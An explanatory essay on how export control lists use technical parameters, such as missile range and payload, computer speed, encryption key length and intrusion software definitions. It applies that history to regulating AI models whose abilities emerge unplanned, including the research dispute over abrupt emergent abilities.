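# Export Control Lists and AI Capabilities That Emerge Unplanned

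## How a control list uses technical parameters

An export control list is an official list of goods, software and technology that people may export only with a government licence. Governments use these lists to slow the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them, and to monitor civilian products that have a military use. Many entries identify an item by technical parameters, which are measurable properties with a cut-off value, such as a rocket's range or a computer's processing speed. Governments and researchers now ask whether the same method can cover the most capable AI models. This is difficult because some of the abilities that make a model dangerous are by-products of training that no design document specified. Whether that makes the method unworkable depends on what parameters do in lists that work.

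### The four regimes and national law

Four groups of supplier countries, usually called regimes, write the main international lists. None of the regimes is based on a treaty. The members of each regime agree on a common list, and each government then writes it into its own law.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which showed that a buyer could misuse nuclear technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The group published its first guidelines in 1978. Part 1 of the guidelines governs items exclusively for nuclear use, and Part 2 governs dual-use items, which also have civilian uses (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington non-profit, gives reactors and enrichment equipment as examples of Part 1 items, and machine tools and lasers as examples of Part 2 items. It counts 48 governments in the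 group.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) does the same for rockets and drones, and the Australia Group does it for the ingredients and equipment used to make chemical and biological weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement has the broadest scope, covering conventional arms and dual-use technology in general. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, puts the Arrangement's membership at 42 countries and traces its origins to a Cold War export control body.

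Changing a list takes time. The European Commission (2025) reported that the regimes made only a few changes in 2024, because Russia's conduct since it invaded Ukraine had made agreement difficult. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the EU's November 2025 update therefore went further than the regimes by including some items that lacked unanimous support there. National law adds more delay. *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises a US rule that put into force changes the nuclear group had agreed in June 2019 and June 2022, so the older ones had waited at least three years.

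In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of weapons, which are on the US Munitions List, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use goods through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). Each entry on the bureau's list, the Commerce Control List, has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).

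In the scheme that BIS publishes, the number is a code whose first digit gives one of ten categories (4 is computers, 9 is aerospace and propulsion). The letter after it gives one of five groups, such as A for equipment or D for software. The next digit gives the main reason for control, such as 0 for national security, 1 for missile technology or 2 for nuclear nonproliferation. So 9A012, the entry for non-military drones, covers aerospace equipment that the US controls mainly for national security. An exporter finds the entry that fits the product, then checks its reasons for control against the destination on the BIS Country Chart to see whether the shipment needs a licence. A product that is subject to the regulations but fits no entry is labelled EAR99, according to *The Commerce Control List* on eCFR, the government's online text of the regulation. Most EAR99 goods need no licence.

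### One entry: 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres

Item 1.A.1 of the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) covers complete rocket systems that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Item 1.A.2 applies the same thresholds to unmanned aircraft, including cruise missiles. The usual explanation for these thresholds is that an early-generation nuclear warhead weighs about 500 kg, and that 300 km is roughly the range needed to strike across a small theatre of war.

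The definitions of payload and range leave a seller little room to understate either figure. Payload is all the mass that the vehicle can carry or deliver, apart from what keeps it flying. For a ballistic missile whose re-entry vehicle separates, that includes not just the explosive but the whole munition, the fuzing mechanism, any decoys, and the re-entry vehicle's guidance equipment. Range is the greatest distance over the Earth's surface that the vehicle can cover in stable flight. The calculation assumes full tanks, the trajectory that carries the rocket furthest, and a standard atmosphere with no wind. For a drone, it assumes a one-way trip at the most fuel-efficient speed and height. Operational restrictions and the reach of the data link do not reduce the calculated range.

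A rocket flies less far with a heavier load. If $R(m)$ is its greatest range with payload $m$, then $R$ falls as $m$ rises, and the entry comes down to one condition:

$$R(500\ \text{kg}) \ge 300\ \text{km}$$

If a rocket is advertised as carrying an 800 kg warhead 250 km, its classification therefore depends on how far it could carry a warhead 300 kg lighter. MTCR members undertake to allow for this trade-off between range and payload when they review an application. A separate entry, Item 19, covers rockets and drones that can reach 300 km with any payload. This matters because a chemical or biological warhead can weigh much less than a nuclear one.

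Most of this measuring is done by calculation. Range depends on the system's design characteristics, so engineers at the exporting firm can work it out from drawings before there is a first flight or a customer. The licensing authority can check the result from the same drawings. All of this happens before the rocket crosses a border, after which the supplier no longer has full control of it.

A rocket that meets the condition belongs to Category I, the most sensitive class. Under the MTCR Guidelines, governments apply a "strong presumption to deny" its export, whatever its intended use. They approve such exports only rarely, after the recipient government has given binding undertakings and the supplier government has taken responsibility for policing how the rocket is used. They do not approve exports of factories for making Category I items. The rest of the Annex is Category II, where governments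 have more latitude. The regime issues no licences, and each decision remains the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government.

Governments can change the export restrictions tied to the 500 kg and 300 km thresholds without changing the thresholds themselves, as three US policy changes show. In July 2020, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States began to treat some Category I drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II, partly to sell more of them. In January 2025, President Biden ordered more flexible review of certain Category I military exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*. A year later, BIS published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that lets exporters send some long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to close partners without an individual licence, provided the drone cannot deliver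 500 kg to 300 km.

### "Specially designed" and catch-all controls

Components such as pumps and brackets have no range, so lists often control them by what the maker designed them for. The MTCR Annex uses several phrases that differ in breadth. "Specially designed" is the narrowest and covers a part only if it has no other function or use. "Designed or modified" is wider, so it covers a titanium-coated pump designed for a missile even if the pump could also move other corrosive fluids. "Capable of" is the widest and applies regardless of the maker's purpose. Item 1.A.1 uses "capable of", so it covers satellite launchers as well as weapons.

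The United States uses "specially designed" in a broader sense. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) calls the definition's structure catch and release. The term catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that the entry describes. It also catches any part or software for use in or with a listed product. BIS gives a garage door opener as an example of an item the term does not cover. The opener sends a coded signal, and someone could in principle wire it to a bomb, but its short range and simple coding are not the properties that make a purpose-built detonating device work.

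The releases then exclude ordinary screws and washers, parts that are also in production for uncontrolled products, and parts or software that a firm developed for general use rather than for a particular product. To claim the last release, the exporter needs documents from the time of development, such as concept designs or marketing plans. Classification then depends on written evidence of what the developer intended, which works better for a pump than for a product whose uses nobody wrote down.

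The other standard supplement is the catch-all control, which requires a licence based on the end use or end user, whether or not the item is on a list. (BIS also uses "catch-all" for list paragraphs that cover unnamed parts.) The American version for missiles is in eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*. An exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the regulations, however ordinary, if the exporter knows it will help build or run a rocket or drone with a range of 300 km or more in one of a named group of countries. Almost anywhere in the world, an exporter also needs a licence if the exporter knows the item will help build or run missiles of any range meant to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An exporter who knows that a customer in one of the named countries builds rockets, but cannot find out their range, needs a licence too.

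BIS can also notify a company that a particular shipment or customer requires a licence. Exporters call the written notice an is-informed letter. No licence exceptions apply, and the bureau refuses the application if it judges that the export would contribute materially to missile proliferation.

Catch-all controls fill gaps in a list, but unlike technical parameters, they work only when the exporter or the government knows what the buyer intends. Part of the missile catch-all also relies on the list's 300 km range threshold.

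### Four tests of a good parameter

Four tests can capture the features that effective entries share. The tests summarize existing practice, but no regime has adopted them in this form.

1. Advance definition: officials can fix the parameter and its cut-off before the item exists.
2. Measurement: the exporter and an inspector can both measure it on the item.
3. Tracking: the value rises and falls with the hazard.
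4. Robustness: nobody can cheaply alter the value while the hazard remains.

A technical parameter is a proxy for a hazard that officials cannot measure directly, so it never tracks the hazard perfectly. A rule based on it may miss hazardous items (under-inclusion) or cover harmless ones (over-inclusion).

The missile entry does well on advance definition and measurement, because its two thresholds apply even to rockets not yet designed and can be checked from engineering data alone. It is also fairly robust to evasion. Adding software that cuts the flight short does not exempt a missile, since operational limits do not count, and a smaller motor or fuel tank would reduce its actual range as well as its calculated range. The entry is weakest just below the range threshold, where a firm can design a missile for 290 km, stay out of Category I, and lose very little range.

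Technical parameters have a more mixed record of tracking the risks that controls target. The MTCR describes the technology in satellite launchers as "virtually identical" to that of a ballistic missile, so controlling them is not the over-inclusion it may appear to be. But cut-offs can become outdated. One paragraph of the drone entry, 9A012, covers aircraft that can stay up for at least 30 minutes but less than an hour and can take off in gusts of 46.3 km/h. BIS loosened the control on that paragraph in January 2026, explaining in the Federal Register that such drones were by then widely available from foreign makers.

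Enrichment equipment is a clearer example. ECCN 2A226, which BIS cites as a model of an entry that names its item exactly, covers valves that are at least 5 mm in nominal size, have a bellows seal, and are made wholly of or lined with aluminium, an aluminium alloy, nickel, or an alloy with more than 60% nickel. These materials resist uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment plants, which corrodes many other metals. An inspector can use a calliper and a materials test to determine whether the entry covers a valve. A manufacturer who switched to a less resistant metal would escape the entry but would have a worse valve for enrichment. Because the entry includes lined valves, a steel body with a nickel lining would still be covered. Tracking is again the weaker point, since other industries also handle corrosive gases.

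Both examples pass most of the tests because physics ties the parameter to the danger. A rocket cannot carry half a tonne 300 km without enough propellant, and a cascade of centrifuges cannot run for long on valves that its gas corrodes. Control lists have worked less well where the parameter was less closely tied to the danger.

### Terms for AI models

Control lists already use technical parameters for computers. BIS defines a supercomputer partly by speed, at 100 petaflops or more of double-precision arithmetic (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second), and partly by size, since all of that capacity must fit within 41,600 cubic feet. AI models are newer to control lists. CFG surveyed the widely accepted multilateral frameworks in 2024 and found that none explicitly classified advanced AI models as dual-use. In January 2025, the United States wrote its own list entry for models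 trained with $10^{26}$ operations or more.

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called model weights. Developers use a training program to set the weights rather than choosing them by hand. The program adjusts them a little at a time until the model's outputs fit a huge body of examples or score well on set tasks. A general-purpose model has been trained broadly enough to do many kinds of task, including ones its developer did not target.

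Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download, while developers of closed-weight models keep them on their own servers and sell access. This difference matters legally because control lists commonly exempt published material. The MTCR Annex, for example, does not control software or technology "in the public domain", meaning material that anyone may pass on without restriction.

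Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A supercomputer's petaflops, by contrast, measure its speed in operations per second. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses each time it answers or acts. The developer uses training compute before release, but users who want better results can often pay for more inference compute afterwards.

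Two kinds of test come up throughout the debate. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare models. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as breaking into a computer network, or help a person do it. Evaluators need a trained model to run this kind of test on, whereas engineers can work out a rocket's range from its drawings.

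## Earlier dual-use hazards that specifications described badly

Export officials had trouble specifying dangerous technology long before general-purpose AI. Limits on computer speed went out of date within a year or two, and limits on encryption strength did not last much longer. When governments defined hacking tools by their function, the definition also caught people who defend networks. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose, which covers new poisons but requires somebody to judge the purpose each time. The first US control on AI software was so narrow that it covered one kind of program and hardly anything else.

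### Computers: a ceiling that followed the market

Fast computers help engineers design warheads, submarines and aircraft, and replace some weapons tests with simulations. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that before the 1990s only a few supercomputers existed and American firms made almost all of them. The Commerce Department rated each machine by its composite theoretical performance, which engineers calculated from the design and expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence for any machine rated above a set ceiling.

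In January 1996 the department sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Tier 3 held about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and its ceiling caused most of the argument. McLoughlin and Fergusson give most of the figures in the table. *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) and *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), two rules from BIS (then called the Bureau of Export Administration), also give the ceilings of August 2000 and January 2001. From 1999 on, the dates are those of the announcements.

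| Date | Ceiling (MTOPS) | Exports it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports generally |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 for all buyers | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 for all buyers | Tier 3 |

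The ceiling for a civilian buyer in Tier 3 rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. By 2001 most new desktop computers ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rule an exporter would have needed a licence to sell one to the Russian army.

Officials based these numbers mainly on what they expected to be on the market soon. The 1996 ceilings drew on a Stanford University study, according to *Export Controls* (1998), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO). The study concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. GAO found no empirical evidence for either conclusion. Officials could not explain why they had set the military ceiling at 2,000 MTOPS, and nobody had analysed what countries of concern would do with the machines. GAO's own survey suggested that Tier 3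 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions.

Later increases followed the same method. The government chose 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because it expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 to go on general sale early the next year. The 2002 ceiling of 190,000 matched a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the justification for that increase and, according to IT World Canada, found that the predicted wide availability of such servers had "not materialized". Only one of the ten companies that GAO surveyed had one. The limit did become outdated, but the government also raised it faster than the market required.

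The computing speed needed for military work did not rise with the ceiling. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray, and a country designing a similar aircraft in 2002 needed no more speed than that. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) counted 172 military applications that had been run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's report justifying the new ceiling discussed 22 of them.

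A computer's speed is also a poor measure of its danger unless its user is known. A 1998 Energy Department study, which GAO summarised, found that a computer's value to a nuclear weapons programme depends heavily on whether the programme has good test data. India and Pakistan exploded nuclear devices in May 1998, and the study judged that both might then make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS.

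Clustering undermined the ceiling more than faster chips did. A cluster links many ordinary computers so that they share one calculation. By May 1999, engineers had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the ceiling the president announced 15 months later. An exporter could ship every part of such a cluster without a licence. Two US nuclear weapons laboratories commented on the problem. Lawrence Livermore warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Los Alamos cautioned that clusters are much harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff must schedule jobs and move data by hand. GAO nevertheless judged the control system ineffective.

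Between 1996 and 2000, the Tier 3 ceiling also depended on whether the buyer was military or civilian, and the exporter had to decide which applied. GAO noted that this was especially hard in China, where telling the two apart could require information that only the US government had. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. In the same period, 17 machines reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

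BIS replaced the metric in April 2006, after the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on a new one. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials explained that MTOPS counted the low-precision operations that cheap chips had gained for multimedia. This overstated their scientific power by as much as a factor of two. It also put off-the-shelf machines on a level with special-order vector computers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and which mattered more to weapons designers. The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only double-precision arithmetic and weights it by type of processor:

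$$\text{APP} = \sum_i W_i R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the peak speed of processor $i$ in teraflops (trillions of operations a second), and $W_i$ is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The ceiling was 0.75 weighted teraflops. A vector machine with a peak speed of one teraflop scored 0.9 and needed a licence for Tier 3, while a machine without vector processors could reach 2.5 teraflops before it needed one.

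APP ranked computers better, but it did not solve the problem of clusters. BIS took Chinese clusters into account when it set the threshold, accepted that China already had that much computing power, and aimed the control at expensive proprietary systems. The threshold also became outdated. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* quotes a US rule that raised it after Wassenaar's December 2009 meeting, and Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* quotes a 2016 rule that raised it again. AI chips now have separate parameters.

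McLoughlin and Fergusson record two arguments for keeping even a poor metric. It gave industry and government a common scale, and its critics could not agree on a replacement. These are fair reasons to have some number, but they do little to show whether the number tracked a danger.

### Encryption: a limit on key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. A key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work for an eavesdropper who has to try them all. In the 1990s the US government worried that foreign states and criminals would use encryption that American intelligence could not break. Key length looked like an excellent parameter for export controls because it is exact, a manufacturer knows it before the product exists, and for a sound cipher it is closely tied to how hard the cipher is to break.

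From 1992, American firms could export certain products with 40-bit keys after a quick review. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 workstations. By then the government had begun to allow exports with 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values, if the exporter promised to build in a way for officials to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Two months later the government said it would drop the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products.

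US export controls limited the key length of encryption products, but a fixed key length protects a message less each year as eavesdroppers' computers improve. The limit eventually permitted only products that a determined student could break, which gave foreign customers good reason to buy elsewhere. The controls also did not cover printed books, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the source code of PGP, an email encryption program, from books that had been legally exported from the United States.

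In January 2000 the United States opened exports of retail encryption of any key length after a technical review, and Wassenaar's members dropped their key-length limit for mass-market products at the end of that year. The main encryption entry still starts at 56 bits for ciphers that use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, but modern products commonly use 128 bits or more, so this threshold no longer distinguishes between them. Whether a product is controlled now depends mostly on exemptions for goods on general sale. Officials still adjust the surrounding entries. For example, the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) gave code-breaking equipment its own entry, 5A004.

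The old export limit on encryption strength weakened web security long after it ended. Web software kept the weak "export-grade" modes for compatibility, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could force many browsers and servers back into those modes and break the encryption.

### "Intrusion software": a definition by function

By 2013 several companies were selling governments software that secretly takes over a phone or computer. No speed or size separates such software from other code, so in December 2013 Wassenaar's members added controls based instead on a definition of what "intrusion software" does. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* describes the intended targets as surveillance tools also known as state trojans or spyware.

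The definition of intrusion software covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside. Members listed the systems and software for creating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself.

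To prove that a flaw in a program is real, security researchers often write code that gets past the program's protections and makes it run outside instructions. A written explanation of how that code works can count as technology for developing intrusion software. On a plain reading, a researcher who sent such an explanation to a foreign software maker so that the maker could fix the flaw might have needed a licence. The definition of intrusion software was based only on function, so it did not distinguish defenders' tools from attackers' tools that perform the same function.

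The problem became acute in 2015 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, which proposed putting the entries into US law. *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that the proposal would have required a licence for every destination except Canada and substantially narrowed the exceptions. Even Privacy International, which had campaigned against the spyware trade, found that the draft lacked clear protections for research. BIS received nearly 300 comments, many hostile. Later that year, the legal complexity of the Wassenaar rules led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw from a hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers win prizes for finding flaws.

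BIS did not finalise the proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2016 members narrowed the wording from tools that "operate" intrusion software to tools for its "command and control". A year later they exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. BIS added the entries to US law in an October 2021 rule that took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original listing.

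That rule came with a new licence exception for cybersecurity exports. Exporters cannot use it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without the owner's permission. The revision therefore made purpose relevant again, because regulators could not tell a break-in from a test by the item's function alone.

### Chemical weapons: lists plus a rule about purpose

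The Chemical Weapons Convention has defined chemical weapons by their intended purpose since it took effect in 1997. Article II counts all toxic chemicals as chemical weapons except those intended for permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine or protection against poisons, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, and neither definition names specific substances.

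The treaty also has three schedules that list chemicals and families of chemicals, with sarin, VX and mustard gas in the first. The schedules determine much of what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely visit, but not what counts as a weapon.

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents from the 1970s onwards. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, revealed its existence in 1992, before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, and published structures of the agents in 2008. The Convention's schedules still did not list them in March 2018, when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local resident, died that July after exposure to the same agent.

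If the treaty had relied only on a list, it would not have covered the chemical the attackers used. Under the general purpose criterion, using the agent to poison people made it a chemical weapon, whatever its structure. In April 2018, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, confirmed Britain's identification of the substance. Russia denied responsibility.

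In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add Novichok agents to the first schedule, the first change to the schedules since the treaty began. The change took effect in June 2020. Two months later somebody poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and the OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled two of the new entries but was not on the list. The new entries described whole families of molecules but did not cover this close relative, although the general purpose criterion covered it too.

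Water companies around the world use chlorine, so scheduling it under the Chemical Weapons Convention would burden many harmless users, and the treaty's members have never done so. The convention's general purpose criterion distinguishes these uses from use as a weapon, but like a catch-all control, it depends on evidence of intent, which often comes after the harm. OPCW investigators did not attribute a March 2017 chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Ltamenah to the Syrian air force until April 2020. A customs officer inspecting a chlorine shipment with a plausible invoice has much less evidence. The clause on "types and quantities" helps somewhat, because a tonne of nerve agent is hard to explain as medical research.

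### The 2020 entry on geospatial AI software

In January 2020 BIS listed a type of AI software, defining it by its design features. The entry, 0D521, covers software for training a deep convolutional neural network, then a standard type of model for recognising images, to analyse geospatial imagery such as satellite pictures. *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), from the law firm Akin Gump, calls this the first dual-use control explicitly on AI software.

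The text appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). To fall under the entry, software had to be "specially designed" for that training and do all four of the following:

1. It provides "a graphical user interface" in which the user marks examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house.
2. It "reduces pixel variation" by adjusting the scale, colour and rotation of those examples.
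3. It trains the network to detect the object.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its "rotational pattern".

Each condition made the entry narrower. A program with the same abilities that took typed commands would not have met the first. A finished detector shipped without the training tools would not have met the third. *New Export Regulations on AI Software Could Signal Narrow Approach* (Flicker, Dayanim and Hutchison, 2020) points to the words "specially designed", which excluded a general tool that could learn to read satellite images unless its developer had built it for that purpose. The type of network the entry specified also dated quickly. In October 2020, Google researchers published the vision transformer, which recognises images with a different kind.

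Some exporters nevertheless found the entry too broad. Akin Gump noted that BIS had not defined "geospatial", so the term might cover the laser scans that self-driving cars make of a street, or even a phone video with location data. Image-recognition software might also commonly compare an object from different angles. The Internet Association (2020), a trade group, complained that the entry covered widely available machine learning with no connection to national security. The entry could be both too narrow and too broad, missing a dangerous program because of its interface and covering a farm-mapping tool because "geospatial" was undefined.

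BIS used 0Y521, a temporary series of entries it created in 2012 for items that no existing entry covers but that may give a significant military or intelligence advantage. (The Y stands for the group letter, which is D here.) The series lets the government quickly require a licence for every country except Canada. According to Akin Gump, officials generally find candidates when a company asks how to classify a new product. Officials therefore usually have a real product to describe.

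An entry in the 0Y521 series lasts one year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can extend it twice, a year at a time, if the United States has asked the relevant international regime to adopt the control. A longer extension requires a formal finding by a senior Commerce official. The United States submitted its proposal to Wassenaar within the first year. Because of the pandemic, members did not formally convene in 2020 and had too little time for the proposal in 2021, according to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), which extended the entry to January 2023.

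The control on geospatial software appears to have lapsed after three years. The official table, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, and CustomsMobile's copy of it, checked in June 2026, both list 6 January 2023 as the date the software becomes EAR99, and neither shows a later extension. The entry is still in the table, but BIS evidently leaves old entries in place, since the table also includes an epoxy that hides components from X-rays, with an expiry date in 2016.

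## What it means for an AI capability to emerge unplanned

BIS could describe the geospatial software of 2020 because its developers had built it for one job. A general-purpose model acquires many abilities in training, and researchers call some of them emergent. They use the word in at least four senses:

1. Abrupt: small models lack the ability, and it appears suddenly in larger ones.
2. Unforecast: nobody predicted that the model would have the ability.
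3. Untargeted: the developer did not aim for the ability.
4. Late-found: people discover the ability only after release, through new ways of prompting the model or new tools connected to it.

An ability can be emergent in one sense and not in the others. Suppose a developer's models get better at hacking with each release because they get better at writing code. The developer can forecast that the next model will be better at hacking even without aiming for that, so the ability is untargeted but forecast.

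### Which senses matter to a regulator

Abilities that nobody forecast trouble officials most, because officials prefer to define a list entry before the item exists. Abilities that the developer did not aim for create a problem of evidence, because the "specially designed" test depends on records of what the developer intended. Abilities discovered late matter most for open-weight models. The developer of a closed-weight model can still restrict access when somebody discovers a dangerous use, but nobody can recall downloaded weights.

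Abruptness matters mainly because it shortens the time between a harmless model and a dangerous one and can make forecasts unreliable. If a dangerous ability always appeared suddenly at the same known scale, officials could put the cut-off there. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that the idea of abilities arriving suddenly at some scale influenced US policy. If they do arrive that way, it is natural to fear a rival "crossing the line" and to focus controls on the computing power needed to cross it.

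### The dispute over abrupt jumps

The two papers that framed this dispute appeared in 2022 and 2023. They dealt with models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which were far weaker than today's.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. The paper collects published results in which models scored near chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, when scores jumped. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ FLOP did no better than guessing, but models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did substantially better.

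The abilities and techniques that Wei and colleagues listed first appeared at scales from $9 \times 10^{19}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a range of almost 30,000 to one. They also warned that the scale for a given ability is not fixed, since better training data might lower it.

One of their examples was unpredicted as well as abrupt. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, which had the same general design and about eight times the training compute, later scored above chance.

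Researchers can discover an ability years after a model is built. OpenAI's researchers described GPT-3 in 2020, and in 2022 others reported that the model reasoned better if the prompt simply told it to think step by step.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of the jumps to the way researchers had scored the tests. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a digit or part of a word. Suppose that the probability $p$ of getting each token right rises smoothly as models grow. If the answer is $L$ tokens long and the test gives credit only when all of them are right, then

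$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, but the curves the formula produces look like the published jumps.

The same arithmetic applies to any task that takes several steps. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of completing all ten is $p^{10}$:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
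|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Improving per-step accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 barely changes the right-hand column, while improving it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24 points. A small test can miss the early progress entirely. On 100 such tasks, a model that gets each step right half the time will solve none about nine times in ten, and so score the same as a model with no ability.

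Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on two arithmetic tasks with four sizes of GPT-3. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of whether the whole answer was right, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but ran many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks from which Wei and colleagues had drawn many examples. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only for an exactly matching answer, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when they used a score based on the probability the model gave each option.

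Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned steadily more probability to the right answers while their test scores stayed near chance. They still thought that scoring without partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have only one answer to get right.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain many of the jumps but probably not all of them, since later work suggests that some of the abruptness is real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Scores on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test, began to improve only once loss fell below a certain level, even under two continuous scoring rules. *Evidence of Phase Transitions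 in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once, though only in small models.

### Why smooth progress can still surprise

Scoring rules that produce jumps are right for some purposes. A thief who completes nine steps of a ten-step break-in does not get the files. Someone who wants to know whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack needs the figure in the right-hand column of the table. That figure can stay near zero for several generations of models and then rise quickly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the question of emergence depends on whether a model has mastered the task as well as on the mathematical form of the score.

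This has already happened in cybersecurity testing. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on the CyScenarioBench benchmark at the end of 2025. Leading closed-weight models began to score above zero after that. A regulator who had only those 0% scores could not have known whether the models were one generation or ten away from succeeding.

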